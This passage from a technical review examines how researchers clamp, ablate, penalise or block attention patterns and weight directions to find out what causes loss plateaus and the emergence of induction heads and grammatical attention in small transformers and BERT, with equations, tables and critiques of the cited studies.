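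The images are handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and a frozen image-recognition network converts them into vectors. Labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't learn which label belongs to which character. It has to find the matching image and copy the label that follows it, which is what an induction head does.

The context always determines the right label, so the Bayes risk is zero and the loss equals the excess risk. With five possible labels, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The models' loss soon fell to about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and stayed there for a long time. The models had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one was right. Then the loss fell abruptly to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. The models also performed well on 100 characters and on pairs of labels not seen in training.

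During the drop, the second-layer heads began to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Singh and colleagues call this difference in attention a head's induction strength. All eight heads developed some, and head 3 developed it first and most strongly.

### Ablating the finished model

Removing any second-layer head other than head 3 from the finished model barely changed its accuracy, and removing head 3 still left it at about 98%. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that none of the heads matters much.

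Singh and colleagues then did the reverse, switching off all of the second layer except one head. Head 3 alone was about 98% accurate, head 2 75% and head 5 65%. The seven weaker heads together therefore do about as well as the strongest one. The weaker heads don't seem to specialise in correcting head 3's mistakes. Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads were generally less accurate than usual on these, so those sequences are probably just harder.

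In the first layer, heads 1, 2 and 5 attended to the previous token. Singh and colleagues ablated groups of first-layer heads in two ways to find out what each group contributed. One way, pattern-preserving ablation, keeps the second layer's attention as it was. The other keeps the second layer's value vectors as they were and lets its attention change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer attention kept | Accuracy with second-layer values kept |
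|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Five other heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

This is another double dissociation. The previous-token heads determine where the second layer attends, and the other five heads help it copy information from those positions. The usual description of an induction circuit leaves out the other five heads' role in copying.

### Training with only one second-layer head

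To find out what the model needed in order to learn, Singh and colleagues trained it again from the same initial weights with seven of the eight second-layer heads disabled throughout. They did this eight times, keeping a different head each time.

Every model learned the task almost perfectly, but the sudden drop in loss came later than in the full model. Seven of the eight runs did not use head 3, so even the head that contributes most to the finished model was not needed to learn the task. Extra heads changed how fast the model learned, at least on this task.

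Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was also the first to emerge in the full model. This suggests that heads compete to reduce the loss and that the fastest one emerges first. But the rest of the order didn't match, since head 1 emerged second in the full model and was the third slowest alone. When Singh and colleagues trained head 3 with any one other head, the loss curve came close to that of the full eight-head model, so two heads provide most of the benefit of eight.

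### Three factors that have to grow together

The models spent much of their training on a plateau before improving abruptly. To explain this, Singh and colleagues use a toy model with three vectors, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, whose product has to match a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j,k} \left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2.$$

The vectors represent parts of a circuit that are useful only in combination. It is easiest to see what happens if each vector is a single number and the target is 1:

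$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

The speed at which $a$ learns is proportional to $bc$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.01, $a$ learns 10,000 times more slowly than it would if both were 1, and the same is true of the other two. Suppose all three start at the same small value $\varepsilon$. They stay equal, and their common value $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2(1 - x^3) \approx x^2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon t}.$$

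For most of the time up to $t = 1/\varepsilon$, $x$ and the loss barely change. Then $x$ rises rapidly and the loss falls sharply. The same process drives $x$ throughout. $x$ grows faster as it gets larger, but its early growth is too small to see in the loss.

Now clamp $c$ at 1. The other two numbers follow $dx/dt = x(1 - x^2) \approx x$, so they grow exponentially and the plateau lasts only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Clamp $b$ as well, and only

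$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 - a, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \varepsilon)^2 e^{-2t}$$

remains. The loss falls fastest at the very beginning, and there is no plateau. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the time until the product reaches one half is:

| Numbers clamped at 1 | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| One | 4.6 |
| Two | 0.7 |

Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction that lowers the loss reduces it by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ when there are only two vectors. When more parts have to work together, the loss is flatter around the starting point and the plateau lasts longer.

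The toy model also shows why a progress measure can't replace a clamp. To measure how much of $a$ the model has learned so far, a researcher could take each checkpoint from an ordinary run, insert the correct $b$ and $c$, and calculate the loss. But $a$ was trained alongside tiny values of $b$ and $c$, so $a$ also improves slowly and then suddenly. The loss curve shows how fast $a$ can be learned by itself only if $b$ and $c$ are correct throughout training.

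### Why final weights are a poor substitute

A simpler way to supply the first layer is to copy its weights from a finished model and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the result depended heavily on which model they used.

The first layer writes into the residual stream along particular directions, and the second layer has to read from the same ones. Different models can choose different directions and still compute the same thing. For any invertible matrix $R$,

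$$\left(W_K R^{-1}\right)\left(R\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\right) = W_K W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}},$$

so the attention scores stay the same if the previous-token head writes in transformed directions and the induction head's key matrix reverses the transformation. A frozen first layer forces the second layer to discover the directions that another model happened to use.

Singh and colleagues trained three models from different random seeds, then paired each trained first layer with a new second layer initialised from the first seed. The second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed. All three first layers could already attend to and copy the previous token, so the difference came from how well their directions suited the second layer's initial weights. An experiment that copies weights therefore cannot separate the benefit of having a component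 from the difficulty of connecting to it. Researchers can avoid favouring one model's directions by clamping activations instead.

### Isolating the parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues kept only head 3 in the second layer and looked for parts of the circuit that would learn without a plateau when they supplied the rest of the circuit.

Making one first-layer head attend entirely to the previous token hardly changed the loss curve, even though researchers often treat this pattern as a sign that induction heads are about to form. Doing the same to all eight first-layer heads made learning far slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying labels.

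Next they supplied the whole first-layer operation, both attending to the previous token and writing it into the current position. This takes two passes. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer first receives A A 0 B A, which is what perfect previous-token heads would pass on, with the query left unchanged, and computes its attention from that. In the second pass, it applies this attention to the original sequence and copies what it attends to.

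To supply matching, they set head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. To supply label copying, they used head 3's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence as the model's output logits.

| Supplied | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Almost unchanged |
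| Previous-token copying | Matching and label copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential |
| Label copying | Previous-token copying and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying and label copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop: previous-token copying, matching and label copying. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying a label to the output was easy. The main results held for all five random seeds they tried.

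The evidence is weaker for previous-token copying than for the other two, because no clamp leaves it as the only part still learning. The case for treating it as a single component rests on how much supplying it changes the curve. A smooth curve also doesn't prove that a part is simple, since two factors in the toy model produce one if both start near their final values. Label copying involves at least two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and may be learned smoothly only because their random starting values are large enough.

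The clamps also change the task slightly. In an ordinary model, the second layer has to separate the original tokens from what the first layer added to them. In the two-pass clamp, the second layer receives the two separately, which makes the task easier. A plateau still remained, so matching and label copying must slow each other down for other reasons.

### More characters and more labels

Using more characters delayed the drop in loss, and so did using more labels. The ordinary loss curves looked much the same, but the clamped runs showed that the two delays had different causes.

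Adding characters made matching slower to learn but not label copying, while adding labels made copying much slower to learn but not matching. This makes sense because a model needs finer comparisons to tell more characters apart and more precise copying to distinguish more labels. When Singh and colleagues supplied only previous-token copying, both changes delayed learning, so the separate causes could no longer be seen.

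This supports the three-part account more strongly than the shapes of the curves do, because each part responds to a different change in the data. The results weren't perfectly consistent, though, as ordinary models learned 15 labels as quickly as 10 with some seeds.

Singh and colleagues suggest that larger vocabularies might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. They didn't test this, and going from 5 labels to tens of thousands of tokens is a large extrapolation. The clamped runs have the practical advantage of finishing much sooner than ordinary training. All these experiments ran on a 2018 laptop.

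### Speeding up learning with the wrong pattern

In another set of runs, Singh and colleagues gave one second-layer head an imperfect attention pattern and left the other heads free to learn. With an induction strength of 1, the loss fell smoothly. As they reduced the strength towards 0, the usual plateau returned.

At a strength of −1, the plateau disappeared again. The clamped head attended only to the wrong label, which was as informative as attending to the right one because the sequence contained only two labels. The model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw this solution appear without a clamp when there were only two labels in total. With more labels, a slightly imperfect version performed poorly on unseen label pairs, which may be why ordinary training doesn't produce this solution.

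The model could use any reliable signal of which label was right. Testing only the correct pattern could easily have suggested that the model needed an induction head.

### Borrowing a layer from another strategy

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used clamping to study why in-context learning sometimes appears and then fades. They gave each of 12,800 characters a permanent label, so a model could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it. The model first learned to copy, then switched to a hybrid strategy in which it remembered the query's label but gave it only if it was in the sequence.

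They then trained new models on sequences with random labels, where only in-context learning works. A model trained from scratch got stuck on a plateau. A model with its second layer and output weights fixed at their final values from the earlier run learned quickly. The model from that earlier run no longer relied on in-context learning, but its second-layer heads still copied labels.

The earlier run had passed through an in-context phase, which might have left useful traces in the weights. So Singh and colleagues repeated the test with second layers from a model trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy. Only layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still enabled in-context learning. The researchers suspect that later layers had become too specialised. But because these clamps fix weights, the layers may also have differed in how easily a new first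 layer could connect to them.

They extended the toy model to cover both strategies:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\|\mathbf{a}^*\mathbf{b}^*\mathbf{c}^* - \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}\mathbf{c}\|^2 + \mu\right)\|\mathbf{d}^*\mathbf{b}^*\mathbf{c}^* - \mathbf{d}\mathbf{b}\mathbf{c}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{a}\mathbf{d}\|^2.$$

The products are tensor products, as before. Both strategies use $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, which represent the shared second layer. In-context learning also requires $\mathbf{a}$, and the hybrid strategy requires $\mathbf{d}$. The last term penalizes having both $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. $\mathbf{d}$ is a longer vector, so it is learned more slowly, but a positive $\mu$ makes it the better choice in the end. In simulations, $\mathbf{a}$ therefore grew first and then faded.

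If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning should win and persist. An experiment approximated this condition by making the matching image in the context identical to the query, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This made in-context matching easier, and in-context learning no longer faded, which is good evidence that the toy model captures something real about the competition.

### Biasing attention in a one-layer model

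A plateau doesn't require an induction circuit. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied one in a model with a single layer and a single head. The model receives 16 numbers and has to output 16 more:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2.$$

In the task Gopalani and Hu call moving-window sum, an input that starts 5, 14, 3 gives an output that starts 5, 2, 0. To calculate $y_i$, the head should attend to $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax because other researchers had blamed its small gradients for plateaus.

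The plateau still appeared, and during it the model got $y_1$ right but tended to repeat a single number in the other positions. Its residual vectors at those positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Between steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably while the loss hardly changed.

That rise is a progress measure, so it can't show that attention was the cause. To test this, Gopalani and Hu intervened from a chosen step $t_0$ onwards, multiplying the attention on the set $\Omega$ of correct positions by a constant:

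$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} c\,A_{ij} & \text{if } (i,j) \in \Omega, \\ A_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This leaves the attention free to learn, unlike a clamp. With $c = 10$ from the first step, the model learned faster, and the average similarity peaked at about 0.6. Starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. With $c = 0.5$ or $c = 0.2$, the plateau and the repetition both lasted longer.

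Learning speeds up or slows down depending on $c$, so it is hard to doubt that attention plays a causal role. But the constant $c$ multiplies both the amount the head reads from the correct positions and the gradients that pass through them, so some of the gain may come from learning the attention itself more quickly.

### Supplying attention or the MLP

Gopalani and Hu also retrained the model with some weights fixed at their final values and the rest reset to random values. Fixing the embeddings and the head's query and key matrices, which together produce the final attention map, removed the plateau. Fixing the value and output matrices too made learning slightly faster. Fixing the final MLP made no real difference to the plateau, and neither did fixing the embeddings and output layer without the attention weights.

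Gopalani and Hu conclude that learning where to attend is the main bottleneck. Their result for the attention map is convincing, because the later layers only needed to learn how to use it. The MLP result is less clear. Singh and colleagues' experiment with copied first layers suggests that a trained MLP is fitted to inputs along particular directions. A new attention layer has to find those directions, so the frozen MLP could have hindered learning as well as helped it. A fairer test would supply the correct modular sum whenever the attention layer delivered the right two numbers, whatever directions it used.

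### Linear maps and cellular automata

Baherwani and colleagues tried a similar intervention on two tasks whose difficulty they could control. In the linear map task, the model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits, usually three, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A matrix $A$ of zeros and ones records which inputs each output depends on.

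An ordinary one-layer model learned this in jumps, one output bit at a time. In each jump examined closely, attention shifted to the relevant inputs. The order of the jumps depended on the random seed, much as the timing of new abilities did in Pythia.

They then added $c \cdot A$ to the attention scores of every head before the softmax. For any allowed pair of positions, this gives

$$\tilde{a}_{t,s} \propto e^{c A_{t,s}} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

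so it works like Gopalani and Hu's multiplication, except that the weights still sum to one. The plateaus disappeared. When each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bias finished learning in under 1,000.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because finding the right inputs is nearly the whole difficulty of the linear map task, and adding $A$ to the scores almost gives the network the solution. Baherwani and colleagues describe the final parity calculation as relatively trivial.

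Cellular automata are a harder test. The model sees a row of coloured cells that changes over time. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of up to 256 rules. The bias shows the model which three cells to read, but the model still has to infer the rule from the earlier rows. With 512 cells per row, ordinary models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

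In ordinary runs, longer rows lengthened the plateau but more rules generally did not, which supports the idea that the search for the right cells caused the delay. However, the relevant positions are fixed in both tasks. An induction head has to find a different position each time, depending on the content, and such patterns may be learned differently.

### An induction head with three adjustable numbers

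Researchers helped the model in all these experiments by supplying something, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) took almost everything away in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a two-layer model that receives $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to produce that item's label.

Each head has a single merged query-key matrix and no value or output matrices, which makes the mathematics manageable. Each layer appends its output to the residual vector instead of adding it, so information from different layers never mixes. With vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights.

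They prove that, under three conditions, training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large $D$ is. The weights must start at zero, each update must use the average gradient over all possible data, and rotating the data must not change its distribution. This symmetry means the average gradient can't favour any direction. The only matrices that favour no direction are multiples of the identity and multiples of a fixed matrix that links a label's position to that of its item. Each multiple is one adjustable number, and there are 19 in total.

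Three grew much larger than the rest during training, and together they form an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches.
- $\gamma$ passes that label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues then fixed the other 16 at zero and trained only these three. The induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so in this setting the other 16 are unnecessary for learning as well as for the final solution. Directions don't have to be matched here because the simplified architecture defines them in advance.

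With further assumptions, including perpendicular inputs and a query that always repeats the last item, they prove that the three numbers emerge in a fixed order: $\gamma$ (label copying), then $\beta$ (matching), then $\alpha$ (attention to the previous item). An untrained attention layer averages over all the positions available to it, so its output includes a little of the right label, which gives $\gamma$ a gradient of order $1/N$. Once $\gamma$ has grown, $\beta$ can start to learn, but its signal passes through two untrained averages and is only of order $1/N^2$. When both are in place, $\alpha$ follows quickly. The total training time is proportional to $N^2$ for large $N$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. Their simulations agreed with this analysis.

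The three numbers correspond closely to Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits, but they don't behave quite like the toy model's factors, each of which has a gradient of exactly zero when the other two are zero. $\gamma$ can always start changing by itself, which is why there is a definite order. The order may also explain why supplying previous-token attention in one head helped so little. If that part normally forms last and quickly, supplying it early saves hardly any time. This is only a guess, because the two models differ in many ways.

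### What a faster run can show

If supplying a component makes a model learn faster, the lack of that component was slowing it down in that setup, but it may not have been the only cause. In the toy model, supplying any one of the three numbers shortens the wait from 99 to 4.6, so a researcher who tried only one could easily have concluded that it was the only bottleneck.

Faster learning also doesn't show that a model has to acquire the component in the way the researcher supplied it. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze every query and key matrix at its random initial values and trained everything else. They compared these models with ordinary ones and with models whose attention weights were random and fixed, and so could not depend on the input. If induction heads could form only by adjusting the query and key matrices, the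 models with those matrices frozen should have failed on tasks that require induction heads.

| Model | Retrieving a paired value | Following two or more matches in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99.99% |
| Frozen query and key matrices | 97.01% | 96.73% |
| Fixed random attention | 11.24% | 48.58% |

The models with frozen query and key matrices still formed induction heads. Attention also depends on the residual vectors, and training can shape those vectors until even random matrices produce useful scores. Fixed random attention failed, which suggests that these tasks require attention that responds to the input.

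As the number of pairs grew, the frozen models' accuracy declined sooner than that of ordinary models. On Wikipedia text, their loss was 3.07 nats per token, compared with 2.78 for ordinary models. That 0.29-nat gap is substantial in language modelling, although Dong and colleagues call the result competitive.

Their results are compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that matching is one of the parts that delay learning. A model may need to match the query with an earlier token but be able to learn this in several ways. The clamps identify the missing function but give much less evidence about which weights must provide it. A researcher has to prevent a particular attention pattern from forming, and see what the model learns instead, to find out whether the model can do without it.

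## Penalising a pattern so that it is not learned

To prevent an attention pattern from forming, a researcher can add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the attention that the model places on a chosen set $P$ of token pairs, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in P} a_{i,j}.$$

With a positive $\lambda$, attention on these pairs raises the loss, so training suppresses the pattern. A negative $\lambda$ rewards the same attention and promotes the pattern.

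A clamp fixes attention at a set value, but a penalty only makes a pattern costly. The model will still learn the pattern if it lowers the training loss by more than the penalty adds. The pressure also depends on how far the pattern has developed. If $z_{i,j}$ is the attention score before the softmax, the penalty on one pair contributes a gradient of

$$\frac{\partial(\lambda a_{i,j})}{\partial z_{i,j}} = \lambda\, a_{i,j}\,(1 - a_{i,j}).$$

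The penalty's gradient with respect to the attention logit is about $0.01\lambda$ in magnitude when the attention weight is 0.01 and $0.25\lambda$ when it is 0.5. It shrinks again as the weight approaches 1, so a penalty that starts late may fail to remove a pattern the head has already learned.

### Attention between grammatically related words

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) introduced this penalty to study how BERT learns grammar. BERT trains by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its heads attend mostly to words with a particular grammatical link to the current one. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" to its verb, "builds", and another to its adjective, "ugly".

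To measure this, Chen and colleagues found the head that best identified the related word for each type of grammatical link. The attachment score is the share of words for which these heads picked the correct related word. When they trained BERT with three random seeds, the score jumped during a steep fall in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing gives 50%.

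As with induction heads, the order of events can't show that the attention pattern caused the ability. Chen and colleagues also had reason to doubt that it did, because the attachment score did not predict BLiMP accuracy or loss across 25 public BERT runs with different seeds. The $R^2$ values they report, −317 and −2,821, can't come from an ordinary fitted line, whose $R^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so it is safer to rely on their plots, which they describe as showing no significant correlation.

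### Suppressing and promoting the pattern

For each pair of related words, the penalty uses the largest attention weight in any head, in each direction:

$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_h a^h_{i,j} + \max_h a^h_{j,i}.$$

Taking the maximum over all heads makes it harder for a neighbouring head to learn the pattern instead, because the penalty applies to whichever head shows it most strongly.

| Attention between related words | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
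|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, the model's grammatical ability never jumped. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little too strong, since 62% is still above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. But the gap did not close between steps 100,000 and 300,000, which suggests that suppression did more than delay the jump.

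Promoting the pattern improved the loss early on but made it much worse later. It also reduced the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 0.74 to 0.59 at step 100,000. BLiMP accuracy did not change significantly. This helps explain the lack of correlation across the 25 seeds. If a model needs only a certain amount of grammatical attention, runs that all have enough of it will differ in grammatical ability for other reasons. In the promoted runs, grammatical ability jumped before the attachment score stopped rising, which also suggests a threshold.

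Promoting a pattern can help when the researcher knows exactly which pattern a task needs. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) reports that, on modular addition, models reached the general solution sooner with a penalty for departing from the right attention pattern than with penalties that only made attention sparser. But inducing a pattern doesn't always produce its usual function. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that first trained on abstract data and developed a few sharply focused heads, which carried the benefit of that training. A regulariser designed to imitate those heads did not provide the same benefit.

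### Lifting the penalty

When the pattern was suppressed, the loss began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, much earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues believe the model was learning a competing strategy that uses wider context instead of grammatical neighbours. Around the same step, its predictions of hidden words began to improve, first when it had a long stretch of surrounding text and later with shorter stretches. Its attention was also less concentrated on the nearest words.

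The results depended on when the penalty ended. When it ended after 3,000 steps, grammatical attention appeared sooner than usual and rose more sharply. When it ended well after the rival strategy had formed, the attachment score never made its usual jump. The models were worst on every measure when the penalty ended while that strategy was forming.

Chen and colleagues argue that learning the simple grammatical pattern too early can crowd out other useful strategies. Their evidence that suppressing it briefly has a lasting benefit is weak. They chose to suppress it for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000. Even at that checkpoint, the model's loss was only 0.02 lower, and the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.

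### Reading times and the phase change

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same penalty to a question from psycholinguistics. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect. A language model's loss on a word, which psycholinguists call surprisal, should therefore help to predict reading times. To measure how much it helps, Aoyama and Wilcox fitted one regression with word length and frequency as predictors and another that also included surprisal:

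$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without surprisal}}.$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood of the reading times, so a higher $\Delta LL$ means that the model's surprisal fits human reading better.

Oh and Schuler found that this fit improves in Pythia models until about 2 billion training tokens and then declines, even though the models keep getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the turning point came from the phase change in which induction heads and grammatical attention appear, and that the 2 billion figure was a coincidence. They trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes, which moved the phase change to different token counts. The point of best fit moved with the phase change on three of four collections of reading data (Dundee, Provo and Natural Stories). The fourth, MECO, showed no such relationship.

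This evidence is stronger than a coincidence in a single training run because the batch size was varied, but batch size affects everything a model learns. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) later found that batch size and context length together predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. The same two settings could also determine when other abilities appear.

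One-layer and two-layer models showed the decline in fit, but a model without attention layers never did. A standard one-layer model can't form induction heads, so induction heads can't be the only cause of the decline.

### Ablating heads one at a time

If particular heads make surprisal less humanlike, removing them from a trained model should make its surprisal fit human reading data better. Aoyama and Wilcox tested this with pattern-preserving ablation, one head at a time, in two GPT-2-style and three Pythia models at five checkpoints around the phase change. For each model, checkpoint and collection of reading data, they correlated the change in fit separately with the heads' prefix-matching scores and their scores for grammatical attention, which gave 200 correlations.

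Some of the correlations looked impressive. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, the correlation between a head's prefix-matching score and the improvement on Dundee after its removal was 0.70. But with 200 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00025. Aoyama and Wilcox report that none of the correlations remained significant after this correction.

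That statement is puzzling, because by a standard test a correlation of 0.70 across 48 heads should pass even this threshold. The inconsistent direction of the correlations is a better reason to doubt a general link. Removing heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit in Pythia and worsen it in the GPT-2-style models, while removing heads with high grammatical-attention scores generally had the opposite effects. More than half of the correlations were not significant even before correction. Aoyama and Wilcox reasonably conclude that they can't attribute the decline to specific heads.

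### Penalising grammar and copying

They then trained two-layer models for 10 billion tokens with penalties from the start and $\lambda$ set to 0.001 or 0.01. One penalty was Chen and colleagues' grammatical one, and the other targeted copying. To apply the copying penalty, they built sequences of 50 to 512 random tokens, repeated each one until it filled the model's 1,024-token context, and penalised attention to the token an induction head would attend to.

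The grammatical and copying penalties both suppressed their targets. The stronger grammatical penalty kept the attachment score low throughout and gave the lowest BLiMP accuracy. Under the weaker one, the attachment score rose briefly, then fell almost to zero. With either copying penalty, even the best head's prefix-matching score barely rose, and the models made less use of context, as measured by a version of the token-loss difference.

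The effect on reading times varied:

- **Grammatical penalty:** By the end of training, Aoyama and Wilcox found that the fit tended to be better than in the ordinary model. On Natural Stories, it levelled off under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one. On Dundee, the penalised models fitted worse around the phase change but declined less, and so finished ahead.
- **Copying penalty:** The results were mixed. The weaker penalty made the final fit worse on Natural Stories, and both strengths made it worse on MECO.

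Many of the penalised models still declined to some extent, so the penalties reduced the problem without removing it.

Ablating heads and penalising their attention patterns appear to lead to different conclusions about whether these patterns make surprisal less humanlike. Aoyama and Wilcox explain the difference by proposing that the phase change alters what the model learns afterwards. For example, it may lead the model to memorise rare words, which people find much harder to predict. Ablating a head doesn't undo what the other weights learned alongside it, whereas a penalty applied from the start can change what the model goes on to learn.

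However, the two experiments also differ in how much they remove, since each ablation disabled a single head while each penalty acted on a pattern across the whole model. If several heads affect the fit together, removing one might barely change it. Ablating all the induction heads at once in the final checkpoint would make a fairer comparison with the copying penalty.

### Less humanlike or simply better trained?

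The fit to reading times peaks early in training and then declines, so anything that slows learning could postpone the decline. Chen and colleagues' suppressed models had a higher loss than ordinary ones, and Aoyama and Wilcox's were worse at grammar. The penalised models may therefore fit reading times better partly because they resemble models with less training. Comparing models at equal loss, instead of after equal amounts of training, would help to separate this effect from that of suppressing the pattern itself.

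In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another account of the peak. An n-gram model predicts a word from its frequency or from the one or two words before it. They found that Pythia models' surprisal generally correlated best with reading times when it was most similar to n-gram surprisal. That similarity peaks at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, which is also about when induction heads appear in Pythia.

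The two accounts may be compatible, because heads that draw on distant context could be the reason a model's predictions move away from those of simple n-grams. If so, penalised models should stay closer to n-gram predictions, and the ones that stay closest should show the smallest decline.

Aoyama and Wilcox treat MECO as an exception and point to known errors in the data. Results from Chinese suggest that reading datasets can also disagree for other reasons. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five sizes of Pythia-style model on the same Chinese text. Larger models predicted reading times better for a detective novel but worse for news reports, and the largest did worst on the Chinese part of MECO. A penalty that improves predictions on one dataset may therefore not improve them on another, regardless of its effect on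 the attention heads.

### Removing directions from the gradient

A penalty requires the researcher to describe the unwanted pattern in advance. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, instead blocked particular directions in which the weights changed. The method uses two training runs:

1. In a reference run, Honarvar saved a small transformer's weights every ten steps and used a singular value decomposition to find directions $u_k$ along which many weights moved together.
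2. Honarvar ranked these directions by how much movement along them had changed the model's output.
3. A new run started from the same initial weights, with the top $K$ directions removed from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - U_K U_K^\top g.$$

The columns of $U_K$ are the chosen directions. The new model's weights could never move along them but were free to move in any other way.

The model had one layer and 13,472 weights. The task was induction on short sequences. For example, after C A B D A, the answer is B. Honarvar trained the model on 864 sequences, tested it on 216 others, and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

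| Directions removed | Accuracy at step 7,000 | Accuracy at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Top 1 | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Top 3 | 21.5% | 35.6% |
| Top 5 | 38.6% | 48.3% |
| Others with similar movement but less effect on the output | 86.1% to 89.1% | 93.2% to 98.0% |
| Top directions with their weights scrambled | 95.7% to 96.0% | 99.5% |

Blocking a single direction out of 13,472 kept accuracy near one third, the rate a model would achieve by guessing among the three other tokens in the sequence. In the controls, blocking a different single direction did far less harm, so restricting the weights does not by itself explain the low accuracy.

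Training stopped at step 10,000, when the restricted models' accuracy was still low but rising. As Honarvar acknowledges, they might have recovered with more time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were unable to learn the task or just learned it slowly. Removing five directions also did less damage than removing one, so the effect did not grow steadily with the size of the restriction.

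The directions came from a completed run with the same initial weights and data. Blocking them prevents the solution that run found, but another model might learn the task differently. Honarvar did not link the directions to particular heads. With only one layer, the model probably solved the short sequences without an induction head, perhaps by using its MLP to combine tokens with their positions. The result is evidence about learning an induction task, but it provides little evidence about induction heads.

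### How a model can get around a penalty

A low score on the targeted pattern doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the function. Chen and colleagues' penalty counts only the strongest head for each pair of words. If all 144 heads in BERT placed a weight of 0.02 on a grammatical neighbour, the penalty would be the same as if only one did, although together the heads could pass on much more information. A model can also move information in two steps, with one head copying it to a third word and a later head reading it from there.

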